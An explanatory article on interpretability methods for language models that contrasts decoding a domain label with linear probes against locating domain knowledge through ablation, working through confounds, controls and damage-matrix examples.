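# Reading a domain from a language model's activations versus locating its domain knowledge

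## What is the difference between recognising a domain and keeping its knowledge in one place?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Training on a very large body of writing gives it some knowledge of biology, law, Spanish and computer code, all stored in one shared set of numbers. Researchers use two kinds of test to study how that knowledge is arranged. In probing, they look for information in the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. In ablation, they disable parts of the model and measure what it then gets wrong.

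Suppose a model receives a question about cell respiration, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal numbers partway through the computation and correctly labels the question "biology". The classifier could succeed whether the facts about respiration sit in a small group of parts that serve only biology or are spread across parts that also serve physics and law, so the label is no evidence that the model has a separate biology section. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), which uses a question on respiration as its example, treats the geometry of a model's activity and the organisation of its parts as separate properties.

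A domain is a class of text with a label, such as an academic subject, a human language or program code. Domain identity is which domain an input belongs to. Domain knowledge is what the model must have learned to answer questions or predict text in that domain. A librarian can shelve a chemistry book by its title without knowing any chemistry. Domain knowledge also contains far more information. A label that picks out one of four equally common subjects carries two bits, while the answers to a thousand unrelated four-option biology questions carry two thousand, and none of those answers follows from the label. A model can therefore represent the label without having the knowledge. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, represents the meanings of words about people and physical objects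 but cannot do the matching reasoning tasks.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through the layers. Transformers usually have between 12 and somewhat over 100 layers, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*.

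Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both take the running vector as input and add their output to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, with some technical details left out, as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

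where h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention and f(l) that of the feed-forward block. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from the start of the computation can still be available dozens of layers later. A classifier that finds "biology" at layer 20 may be detecting little more than the word "mitochondria", which was already in the vector before layer 1.

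A feed-forward block has a hidden layer inside it, and a neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. For a given token each neuron produces a single number, z, and the block's output is a weighted sum:

f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

Here v₁ is neuron 1's fixed vector, and z₁ sets how much of it goes into the running vector. Armstrong and colleagues count 250,880 of these neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters.

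In the formula, the z values and the running vector are activations, which the model computes for each input and then discards. The v vectors are weights, which are set in training and don't change with later inputs. The weights hold what a model has learned, and Barolo puts about two-thirds of them in the feed-forward blocks. Activations show what those weights do with one particular text.

### Probing and ablation

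A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's stored activations while the model stays fixed. For each candidate label, the probe multiplies every coordinate of the activation vector by a learned number and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. If it does clearly better than chance and suitable controls on inputs outside its training set, the label is linearly decodable. Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the method has a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to tell from brain activity which stimulus a person received.

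Ablation means replacing chosen activations or weights with zero, an average or values from another input, then measuring how much the model's performance drops. A random control does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons or directions. Setting z₁ to zero on every input has the same effect as deleting v₁, so ablation tests the effect of stored weights, which a probe does not.

### Five separate claims

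Discussions of where a model stores its knowledge of a domain tend to conflate several claims. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, makes a similar complaint about work on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. There are five separate claims about domains, and each needs its own test.

| Claim, with biology as the domain | Test that bears on it |
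|---|---|
| The label "biology" is decodable | Train a linear probe and score it on new texts |
| The model uses the decoded information | Remove or change that information in the activations and see whether the output changes |
| A part is necessary for biology | Ablate the part and compare the loss in biology with the loss under a random control |
| Removal of the part does selective damage | Measure the loss in other domains under the same ablation |
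| Biology knowledge is localised | Look for a small set of parts that is necessary for biology and whose removal does selective damage |

Let D(S, biology) be the increase in error on biology after ablating a set of parts S, minus the increase after ablating a random set of the same size. S is necessary for biology if D(S, biology) is clearly above zero. Ablating S does selective damage if D(S, biology) is also clearly greater than D(S, law), D(S, history) and the value for every other domain tested.

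A part of the model can be necessary for answering biology questions without being specific to biology. The model needs the parts that handle English grammar to make sense of the questions, but removing them would ruin its answers on law and history as well. Even damage confined to biology doesn't show that the removed part held most of the biology knowledge. If removing a thousand neurons lowers biology accuracy by five points and has no effect elsewhere, and the model still answers most biology questions, then most of the knowledge is probably somewhere else. The size of the set also matters, because a "biology set" that includes half the model barely narrows down where the knowledge is.

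A probe may decode information that the model does not use. Millière cites a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from a model's activations. They found that how well a probe could read a feature was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

Quirke's main example suggests that a part can pass both a probe test and an ablation test without using what the probe reads. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked to add or subtract clock times, ablating five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The drop was at most 0.486 nats for any other type of question, so the damage was fairly selective. Probes on the heads that Quirke selected in this model could also tell the types of question apart, with accuracies between 0.77 and 0.91.

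Quirke then copied the activation of the most important head from an addition question into a subtraction question. If that activation carried the instruction to add, the answer should have moved towards the one that addition gives. The addition answer did gain 1.209 nats, but a control copy between questions with the same operation produced a gain of 1.338, so the head seems to have carried general context rather than a specific instruction to add. The result covers only the heads that Quirke tested, and the instruction may well travel through other parts of the model. Still, it shows that a model does not necessarily use the information we can read from a head, even when it needs that head.

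An ablation also does not show why a part matters. A neuron might store something about respiration or pass on what other neurons store, and removing it would make the model fail the question in either case. Ablation can therefore localise knowledge only in the sense of showing where removal harms the model's performance.

### Double dissociation

The reasoning behind the ablation claims comes from neuropsychology, which studies the mind partly through the effects of brain damage. Neuropsychologists have long distinguished activity that accompanies a function from tissue that the function needs. According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023), the advantage of studying brain lesions over ordinary brain imaging is that lesions can identify regions that are necessary for a function and not merely involved in it.

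The classic pattern is the double dissociation, in which damage to one brain area impairs function A but spares function B, while damage to another area impairs B but spares A. If damage harms biology and spares law, biology may simply be the more fragile subject. A second lesion that harms law and spares biology makes that explanation much less plausible.

Some of the best-known cases concern domains of knowledge. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describe Warrington and Shallice's study of four patients with brain damage from herpes encephalitis. The patients had great difficulty identifying living things, such as a spider or a duck, and generally less difficulty with objects such as an umbrella. Warrington and McCarthy reported two stroke patients with the opposite pattern. By the late 1980s, psychologists were also damaging artificial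 networks. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections and removed units in a network that had learned to read, it showed characteristics of acquired dyslexia.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls double dissociation the gold standard for showing that a system has separate modules. In a language model, this would require two sets of neurons, where removing one makes the model lose its knowledge of biology but not of law, and removing the other does the reverse.

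Even so, damage that affects one domain more than another does not always mean that their knowledge is stored in separate parts. Guest and colleagues cut connections in a network whose knowledge all passed through one shared hub, and the network became worse at naming artefacts than at naming animals. Neither category had a separate store, and they traced such differences to statistical properties of the training items. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which full double dissociations arise in distributed networks. The size of the effect therefore matters. If removing a set of neurons nearly abolishes one domain and leaves the others intact, that is much stronger evidence of separate storage than a difference of a few points.

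The result can also depend on what counts as a part, which could be a neuron or a direction. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations, and researchers can remove a direction while leaving every neuron in place. Saha and colleagues compared ablating neurons with ablating directions in small networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks, using one pair of tasks with no computation in common. In one type of network, ablating neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, and ablating groups of directions gave 0.47. So a domain that is not localised in neurons may still be localised in directions.

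### Four combinations

Whether a domain is decodable is a separate question from whether its knowledge is localised, so there are four possible combinations. The examples below are invented.

A domain can be decodable from a model's activations and also have its knowledge localised in a small set of neurons. Suppose a model with 50,000 neurons has been trained on English prose and on chess games in standard notation. A probe on its activations distinguishes the two with 99% accuracy. Setting 500 particular neurons to zero ruins the model's predictions of chess moves without affecting its predictions of English, and setting a different 500 to zero ruins only its predictions of English.

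Suppose another model of the same size is trained on school textbooks in biology and history. A probe identifies the subject correctly nine times in ten, because words like "enzyme" and "treaty" indicate which it is. But removing any set of 500 neurons that researchers select for biology lowers the model's accuracy by about three points in both subjects, and so does removing a random set. Biology is decodable in this model but not localised, because the neurons that help to recall facts about enzymes also help to recall facts about treaties.

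A domain can also be neither recognisable from the model's activations nor kept in one place. Suppose someone divides quiz questions by whether their author wrote them on an odd or an even day of the month. A probe identifies the group correctly half the time, as expected by chance, and no ablation lowers the model's accuracy more on the odd-day questions than on the even-day ones.

The remaining combination, localised but not decodable, needs a more contrived example. Suppose a model answers questions about spare parts from two catalogues. A part belongs to catalogue A if the first and last digits of its number are both odd or both even, and otherwise to catalogue B. At layer 5 the activations record only whether each of these digits is odd or even. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of these two separates matching pairs from mismatched ones, so a probe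 fitted by logistic regression, the usual method, does no better than guessing. By layer 20 the model has combined the digits, and 40 neurons there respond only to parts from catalogue B. Setting those neurons to zero removes the model's knowledge of catalogue B and nothing else. A probe on layer 20 would have found the label. A probe's failure therefore applies only to the layer and kind of classifier tested, and the label may be easy to read a few layers later.

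## What does a domain probe measure, and when does it mislead?

A domain probe tests whether a weighted sum of a model's activations predicts the domain of texts it was not trained on. A high score may mean that the activations represent what a question is about. The probe may also be picking up a word common in biology questions, such as "enzyme", or signs that the biology questions all came from one dataset. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how researchers built the probe and what they compared it with.

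### Building a domain probe

Researchers start with labelled texts, such as exam questions sorted by subject, and divide them into training, development and test sets. Questions about the same passage should all go into the same set, because otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising the passage. The researchers then run the model on each text and store the activations, usually from the residual stream after each layer.

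A question of 80 tokens produces 80 vectors at each layer, but the probe takes only one. One option is to use the last token's vector. Most current language models are causal, meaning a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token's vector, and that token is generally a punctuation mark. The alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens.

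For an activation vector h, a logistic-regression probe computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights for each domain, b has one constant for each, and the softmax function turns the domains' totals into probabilities that add up to one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use this form. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also subtract the average training activation from h first. With four domains and 1,536 coordinates, A and b contain 4 × 1,536 + 4 = 6,148 numbers.

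Training chooses these numbers to minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖A‖²

over the N training texts. The sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability, and the term with α penalises large weights. Researchers set α on the development set. They can choose the layer there too: *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate logistic regression at every layer, picks the layer with the best development score and then applies that probe to the test questions. Choosing among 32 layers by their test scores would favour whichever layer happened to get lucky.

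### Why training accuracy proves nothing

A probe can be perfectly accurate on its own training texts even when the labels are meaningless, because it can have more adjustable weights than training texts. Armstrong and colleagues have a pool of 1,017 subject questions, and the running vector of their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1,536 coordinates. Requiring the score for "biology" to equal exactly 1 on every biology question and 0 on every other question gives 1,017 linear equations, one for each question, with 1,537 unknowns (the 1,536 weights and the constant).

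A system with more unknowns than equations generally has a solution for any values on the right-hand side, though it may not if some of the activation vectors are redundant, for example because two questions produce the same one. Solving the system once for each of the four labels gives a probe that classifies all 1,017 questions correctly. The same calculation works if we assign the labels at random. More data helps only gradually. With two labels, a probe can still perfectly separate half of all possible labellings of 3,074 items, twice the number of unknowns.

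Testing the probe on held-out questions removes this problem. If we train a probe for the die-roll labels on 814 of the questions and test it on the other 203, it should get about 25% of the test questions right, with a standard error of about three percentage points. A score of 85% would be about 20 standard errors higher, so luck could not explain it.

But held-out accuracy only rules out memorisation of individual items. Anything other than the domain that correlates with the label in both the training and test questions will raise the held-out score too.

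### Evidence that activations separate domains

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, looked for domains in four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They grouped 30 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into mathematics (1,064 questions), biomedical subjects (2,528), law (1,763) and humanities (2,003). They ran 5,000 of these questions through each model and recorded the last token's activations at every layer.

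Their main evidence is a summary statistic, the standard deviation of the activation vector's coordinates, computed for each question at each layer. This gives each question a curve with one value per layer, or 32 values for Phi-3-mini. Curves from the same domain tended to lie close together, and the differences between domains grew in the later layers. But mathematics and biomedical questions overlapped in several models, most of all in Gemma-2B, and in Llama2-7B only law stood out at first glance.

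The researchers checked whether the pattern depended on MMLU by adding 5,000 samples from other sources, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA), legal holdings (CaseHOLD) and articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The domains still separated. When they varied the prompts' wording across 12 datasets, Phi-3-mini's curves changed somewhat in the early layers, particularly for law, but were stable from layer 16 onwards. They also examined public versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama2-7B that other developers had trained further on material such as mathematics, medicine or law. The domains mostly remained separate, although they overlapped more in the medical version of Llama2.

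These curves plot the standard deviation of an activation vector's coordinates, not the results of a probe. When the coordinates average close to zero, their standard deviation essentially measures the vector's length. A linear probe would separate two vectors of equal length that point in different directions, but the curves would not. The curves can also differ because the questions in one domain are longer or have another format. They therefore show that activations differ between these groups of questions, but not that the domain is linearly decodable.

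Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also trained a classifier on the raw activations. It was a neural network with three fully connected layers, not a linear probe, and its main version received the activations of all 32 layers of Phi-3-mini at once. They trained it on 4,000 MMLU questions and used it to route new ones. Questions it labelled as mathematics went to a version of Phi-3-mini with extra mathematics training, biomedical questions went to a medical version, and law and humanities questions went to the original model. The table gives the share of questions that the chosen model answered correctly. DeBERTa, in the last row, is a separate, smaller language model that the researchers trained to classify the text of the question.

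| How the question reaches a model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | MedMCQA | USMLE | CaseHOLD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the model assigned to the dataset's domain | 0.683 | 0.400 | 0.057 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.352 |
| Classifier on Phi-3-mini's activations | 0.665 | 0.560 | 0.144 | 0.270 | 0.241 | 0.492 | 0.395 |
| DeBERTa classifier on the question text | 0.668 | 0.395 | 0.060 | 0.261 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.350 |

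The average rises from 0.352 to 0.395, a relative gain of 12.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. Every GSM8K question is about mathematics, so a perfect domain classifier would send all of them to the mathematics version and score 0.400. The activation classifier scored 0.560, so it must have sent many of them to another model. The DeBERTa classifier scored 0.395, close to 0.400, so it probably labelled the domain more faithfully. The routing result suggests that activations contain information about which model will answer a question correctly, which is useful but different from information about the question's domain.

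### When the vocabulary gives the domain away

The simplest alternative explanation for a domain probe's high accuracy is that the probe detects words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can identify the input token with high accuracy from activations in the earliest layers. A probe can therefore use information about which words are present to predict the domain.

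With mean pooling we can write this down exactly for the start of the computation. Let e(w) be the vector that the model assigns to token w before the first layer, n(w) the number of times w occurs in a text and T the text's length. In a model that adds no position information at this stage, the pooled vector is

(1/T) Σₜ e(xₜ) = Σ_w (n(w)/T) e(w)

This is a weighted sum of word frequencies, so a linear probe on it is a linear classifier of word frequencies. It can succeed without any processing by the model.

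The natural control is a bag-of-words baseline, which trains the same kind of classifier directly on word counts without using the model. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), the labels are six levels of thinking that exam questions call for, from recall upwards. TF-IDF identified the level correctly 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, even though these levels sound more abstract than academic subjects.

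How much activations add beyond word patterns depends on the label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word patterns alone reached 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and attempts to trick a model out of its safety training. For sentiment, they reached 0.83, while a method based on activations reached 0.97, because phrases like "not bad" depend on how words combine. Academic subjects are probably more like the first two labels, since a single technical term often identifies the subject. Human languages and program code are even easier to identify from word patterns alone.

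A harder test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applies this test to probes that classify the capabilities a user's request calls for, with one label for each of three dimensions. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text-based classifiers. So the activations held information that those classifiers could not extract from the text. A domain version of the test could use a legal question about a gene patent or a statistics problem about hospital patients.

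Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained model with the same structure but random weights. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, an older language model, and randomised everything above them. Probes for parts of speech scored 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the trained one. For relations between two phrases in a sentence, the scores were 69.1% and 75.2%. The probes kept most of their accuracy without any trained layers above the word vectors, and a domain probe may lose even less, because a few words can reveal the domain.

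If a probe only matches these baselines, the domain is still linearly decodable from the activations. But the result then shows only that the texts contain distinctive words and that the model has not discarded them, most of which we could have established without a language model.

### When the label coincides with the source

Researchers often assemble domains from different datasets, which differ in features such as text length, punctuation and phrasing. A probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the domain and still score well on held-out questions from the same dataset.

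In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven models for writers' proficiency in a foreign language, using 6,049 essays from nine collections. They scored the probes' agreement with human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The probes averaged 0.587 when a random fifth of the essays was held out. When an entire collection was held out, the average fell to 0.379, and the probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

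The makeup of the collections explains how this can happen. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays had one of two neighbouring proficiency levels, so a probe that detected only that the text was Italian could usually come close to the right level. Proficiency is a vaguer label than academic subject, so a domain probe may well transfer better, but only a test on new sources can show whether it does.

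The subject questions of Armstrong and colleagues have the same problem. Their "elementary science" class consists of all the items from two datasets, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, while the other three classes come from MMLU. A probe that detected only the source dataset would classify all the elementary science questions correctly, and these make up more than two-fifths of the pool. If the other three classes are about equal in size and the probe assigned their questions at random among them, its accuracy would be a little over 60%, whereas the paper reports more than 85%.

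*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to measure a known confound. Its labels depended partly on an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. In one control, the researchers gave each position a single random label and trained a new probe, which could learn these labels only by identifying the position. In another, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

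For domains, we could replace position with dataset. Giving each dataset one random domain label would show how well a probe can recognise the source. Shuffling labels within each dataset would show how much of the score comes from each dataset's mix of domains. Shuffling changes nothing when a dataset contains only one domain, as ARC-Challenge does in Armstrong and colleagues' pool, so researchers would need elementary science questions from another source.

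A probe could also learn to recognise each subject in a domain separately, without finding anything they share. We can test for this by leaving out a whole subject during training. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues' biomedical group, for example, contains 13 MMLU subjects, from anatomy and virology to college chemistry. If a probe trained on 12 of them still labels questions from the remaining one as biomedical, it has found something more general.

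### When the last token encodes the answer

The choice of token can also introduce a confound. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave their models complete multiple-choice questions and found that the last token's activations clustered by the answer letter the model was about to predict, rather than by the content of the question. This makes sense because the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token, which is almost certain to be A, B, C or D after a list of options and the word "Answer:".

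They responded by giving the models only the question text, without the options or the word "Answer:", and averaging the activations over all tokens. This removes the letters, but averaging makes the probe more like a word-count classifier, at least in the early layers, as the formula for the pooled vector shows. A bag-of-words baseline is therefore especially important for pooled probes.

If the correct letters are spread evenly across subjects, the predicted letter mostly adds noise that makes the domain harder to find. When domains differ in format, the predicted answer can cause false positives. In the prompts that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used, MMLU questions had options labelled A to D, MedMCQA questions had options numbered 0 to 3, and GSM8K questions asked for a free answer. The last token's activations could separate these datasets by the kind of answer that comes next, even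 if the model had no representation of medicine or mathematics. Using the same format for every question would prevent this.

### When the classes are unequal

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how common each label is. Of the 7,358 MMLU questions that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues grouped, 34% were biomedical and 14% were about mathematics. A classifier that always answered "biomedical" would be right 34% of the time, compared with 25% if the four domains were equally common. The effect is larger when a probe detects a single, rare domain. If 5% of the texts are about law, a probe that never answers "law" is 95% accurate.

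One remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each domain and average the results. The classifier that always predicts "biomedical" then scores 100% on one domain and zero on three, for an average of 25%. The separate accuracies also show which domains the probe confuses. AUROC also works for a single domain because it does not depend on how common that domain is. Researchers can also use the same number of training texts from each domain, but this discards data from the larger ones.

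### When the probe can learn arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the activations and how much from the probe's own ability to learn. They probed ELMo for part-of-speech tags, which label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and using that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

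A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, because the network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies "selectivity", but other studies use that word for properties of neurons, so "margin over the control task" is clearer here. The margin was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its margin to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

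The margin can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its margin was 5.4 points larger on the second. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes on more recent language models could identify a word's dictionary form accurately in the early layers, but with a margin close to zero. For inflection, such as tense or number, the margin was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

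A small margin over the control task does not prove that the model lacks the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that we then cannot tell whether the probe used relevant structure or spurious features. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control tasks. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is to memorise a list of words and their tags, so the control differs from the real task in more than having random tags.

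A control task for domains has to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a subject. Hewitt and Liang could test their random tags on new sentences because the same words recurred. Whole questions rarely do, so if each question had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new questions and the comparison would be uninformative. With 30 MMLU subjects, we could assign each subject at random to one of four groups and retrain the probe. If it sorts held-out questions into these arbitrary groups nearly as well as into mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities, it has probably learned to recognise the 30 subjects and memorised which group each belongs to, in which case the four domains have no special status in the activations.

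Voita and Titov address the same problem by measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They describe the task as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without any help, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, where a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

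L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum covers all labels after the first t₁ and pᵢ is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label.

Suppose there are 1,000 texts from four domains. Without a probe, encoding their labels takes 2,000 bits. If the first 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives the correct label for each later text a probability of 0.9, the first 100 labels take 200 bits and the rest take about 137. A probe that needed 800 examples to become that good would shorten the code far less. The code's length, called the description length, is therefore small only if the labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn from the activations.

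On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, a modest difference. The description length, which is the length of the code for the tags, differed far more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten versions of the probe on those word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

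However, description length does not detect the earlier confounds. If every biology question in a dataset begins with the same phrase, a probe will learn the label from a few examples and the code will be very short. Researchers need to compare description lengths against word counts and across sources, as they would with accuracy.

### What a well-controlled probe shows

Suppose a linear probe beats a bag-of-words baseline and an untrained model by a wide margin, keeps most of its accuracy on new datasets and held-out subjects, and does much worse on arbitrary groupings of subjects. We can then conclude that a linear probe can decode the domain label from that layer's activations, for the kind of text tested, and that training the model has made the label easier to decode than from the words alone.

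A probe's success in reading a label does not show that the model relies on it. Wang and colleagues tracked 12 linguistic properties at 19 points in the training of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each point they trained probes and measured how sensitive the model's next-token predictions were to changes in its activations along the probes' directions. Probe scores usually kept rising during training, even as the sensitivity for several properties, including parts of speech, peaked and then declined, though it stayed above the level of the control task.

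A probe also does not show which parts of the model are necessary for a domain or where the model stores its knowledge of that domain, because researchers remove nothing from the model when they train a probe.

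## What does an ablation measure, and when does it mislead?

To find out whether a domain is localised, researchers have to ablate several sets of neurons and measure the loss in several domains each time. The outcome depends heavily on how they choose the neurons and what they replace the activations with.

### From activations to a damage matrix

Armstrong and colleagues run a model on texts from K domains and record M(d, n), the mean absolute activation of neuron n on domain d. The neuron's activation share for that domain is

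σ(d, n) = M(d, n) / Σₑ M(e, n)

where the sum covers all K domains. With four domains, a neuron that is equally active on all of them has a share of 0.25 for each. If its share for biology is 0.60, the other three domains account for the remaining 0.40. When these three are equal, each has a share of 0.133, so the neuron is 0.60 / 0.133 = 4.5 times as active on biology as on each of the others.

For each domain, the researchers rank the neurons by how far their share exceeds 1/K and take the top 2% as the domain neuron set. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is 5,017 neurons. They set these neurons to zero at every token and measure the model's error on every domain. They then do the same with a random set R of equal size. The net damage to domain e from ablating S(d), the set for domain d, is

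Δ(d → e) = L(e; S(d)) − L(e; R)

where L(e; S) is the error on domain e with the set S ablated. The error can be the percentage of wrong answers or the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p when p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. The damage matrix has one row for each ablated set and one column for each tested domain. If every domain is localised, the entries on the diagonal are large and the others are close to zero.

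The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell gives the raw loss of accuracy in percentage points, with the net loss in brackets.

| Ablated set | Biology | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Biology | 12 (4) | 9 (2) | 7 (1) |
| Law | 9 (1) | 10 (3) | 7 (1) |
| Mathematics | 10 (2) | 8 (1) | 11 (5) |

Ablating the biology set lowers biology accuracy by 12 points, but ablating a random set lowers it by 8, so only 4 points are due to the choice of neurons. The net loss from the same ablation is 2 points in law and 1 in mathematics. Whether we can distinguish a 4-point loss from a 2-point loss depends on the number of questions. Suppose there are 200 per domain, and on 10% of them the model is right under one of the two ablations, biology or random, but wrong under the other. The standard error of each net loss is then about 2.2 points, so the difference between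 biology and law could easily be chance.

A row shows how one ablation affects different domains, some of which may be more fragile than others. A column avoids this problem because it compares different ablations on the same test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use columns to compute a "specificity gap", which is a task's loss from ablating its own set minus its average loss from ablating the other tasks' sets. For biology in the invented matrix, the gap is 4 − (1 + 2)/2 = 2.5 points. The raw losses give the same answer, 12 − (9 + 10)/2, because the random control cancels out. But we still need the rows to see whether ablating the biology set also harms performance on law.

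### Choosing the neurons

The simplest method is to choose the neurons with the highest mean activity on a domain. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) applies it to medicine. Zeroing the top 1% of neurons reduced medical performance by 20%, zeroing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%, and zeroing all of them reduced it by 93%. But many neurons that are very active on medical text are very active on any text, so these losses alone do not show that the neurons are specific to medicine.

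Activation share corrects for this by comparing domains, but it doesn't account for how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with a mean activation of 0.009 on biology and 0.001 on each of three other domains has a share of 0.75 for biology, even though it barely activates in any of the four domains.

Activation entropy uses how often a neuron is active instead of how strongly. Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to find neurons for particular human languages. Let p(d) be the fraction of tokens in domain d on which the neuron is active, and let q(d) be p(d) divided by the sum of these fractions over all domains. The entropy is

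H = −Σ q(d) log₂ q(d)

Researchers select neurons whose activity has low entropy across domains. With four domains, entropy ranges from zero for a neuron that is active on only one to 2 bits for a neuron that is active equally often on all four. But *CRANE* (2026) warns that a neuron can be active without being functionally necessary, and selects neurons by their relevance to the model's output instead.

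Attribution patching takes the output into account by estimating what would happen if we replaced each neuron's activation. Han and colleagues use pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". They compute

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

for each neuron, where z is its activation and the gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the correct answer changes with z. If a neuron's activation differs by 3 between the inputs but its gradient is zero, it scores zero. A difference of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.8 gives a score of 0.4. To score neurons for a whole domain, *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) averages attribution scores over the training questions of a legal benchmark.

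Attribution patching can only find neurons whose activations differ between the two inputs in a pair. If both inputs are biology questions, a neuron that responds equally to all biology questions scores zero, even if the model can't answer any of them without it. The method also assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, which may not hold when the activation changes a lot.

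Different attribution methods can select quite different parts of the model. Li and Subramani compared two of them on six tasks, including addition and science exam questions. For the same task, the two methods' sets of neurons had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16, meaning 16% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. For sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the index was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the sets one method chose for two different tasks.

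### Why a very active neuron need not matter

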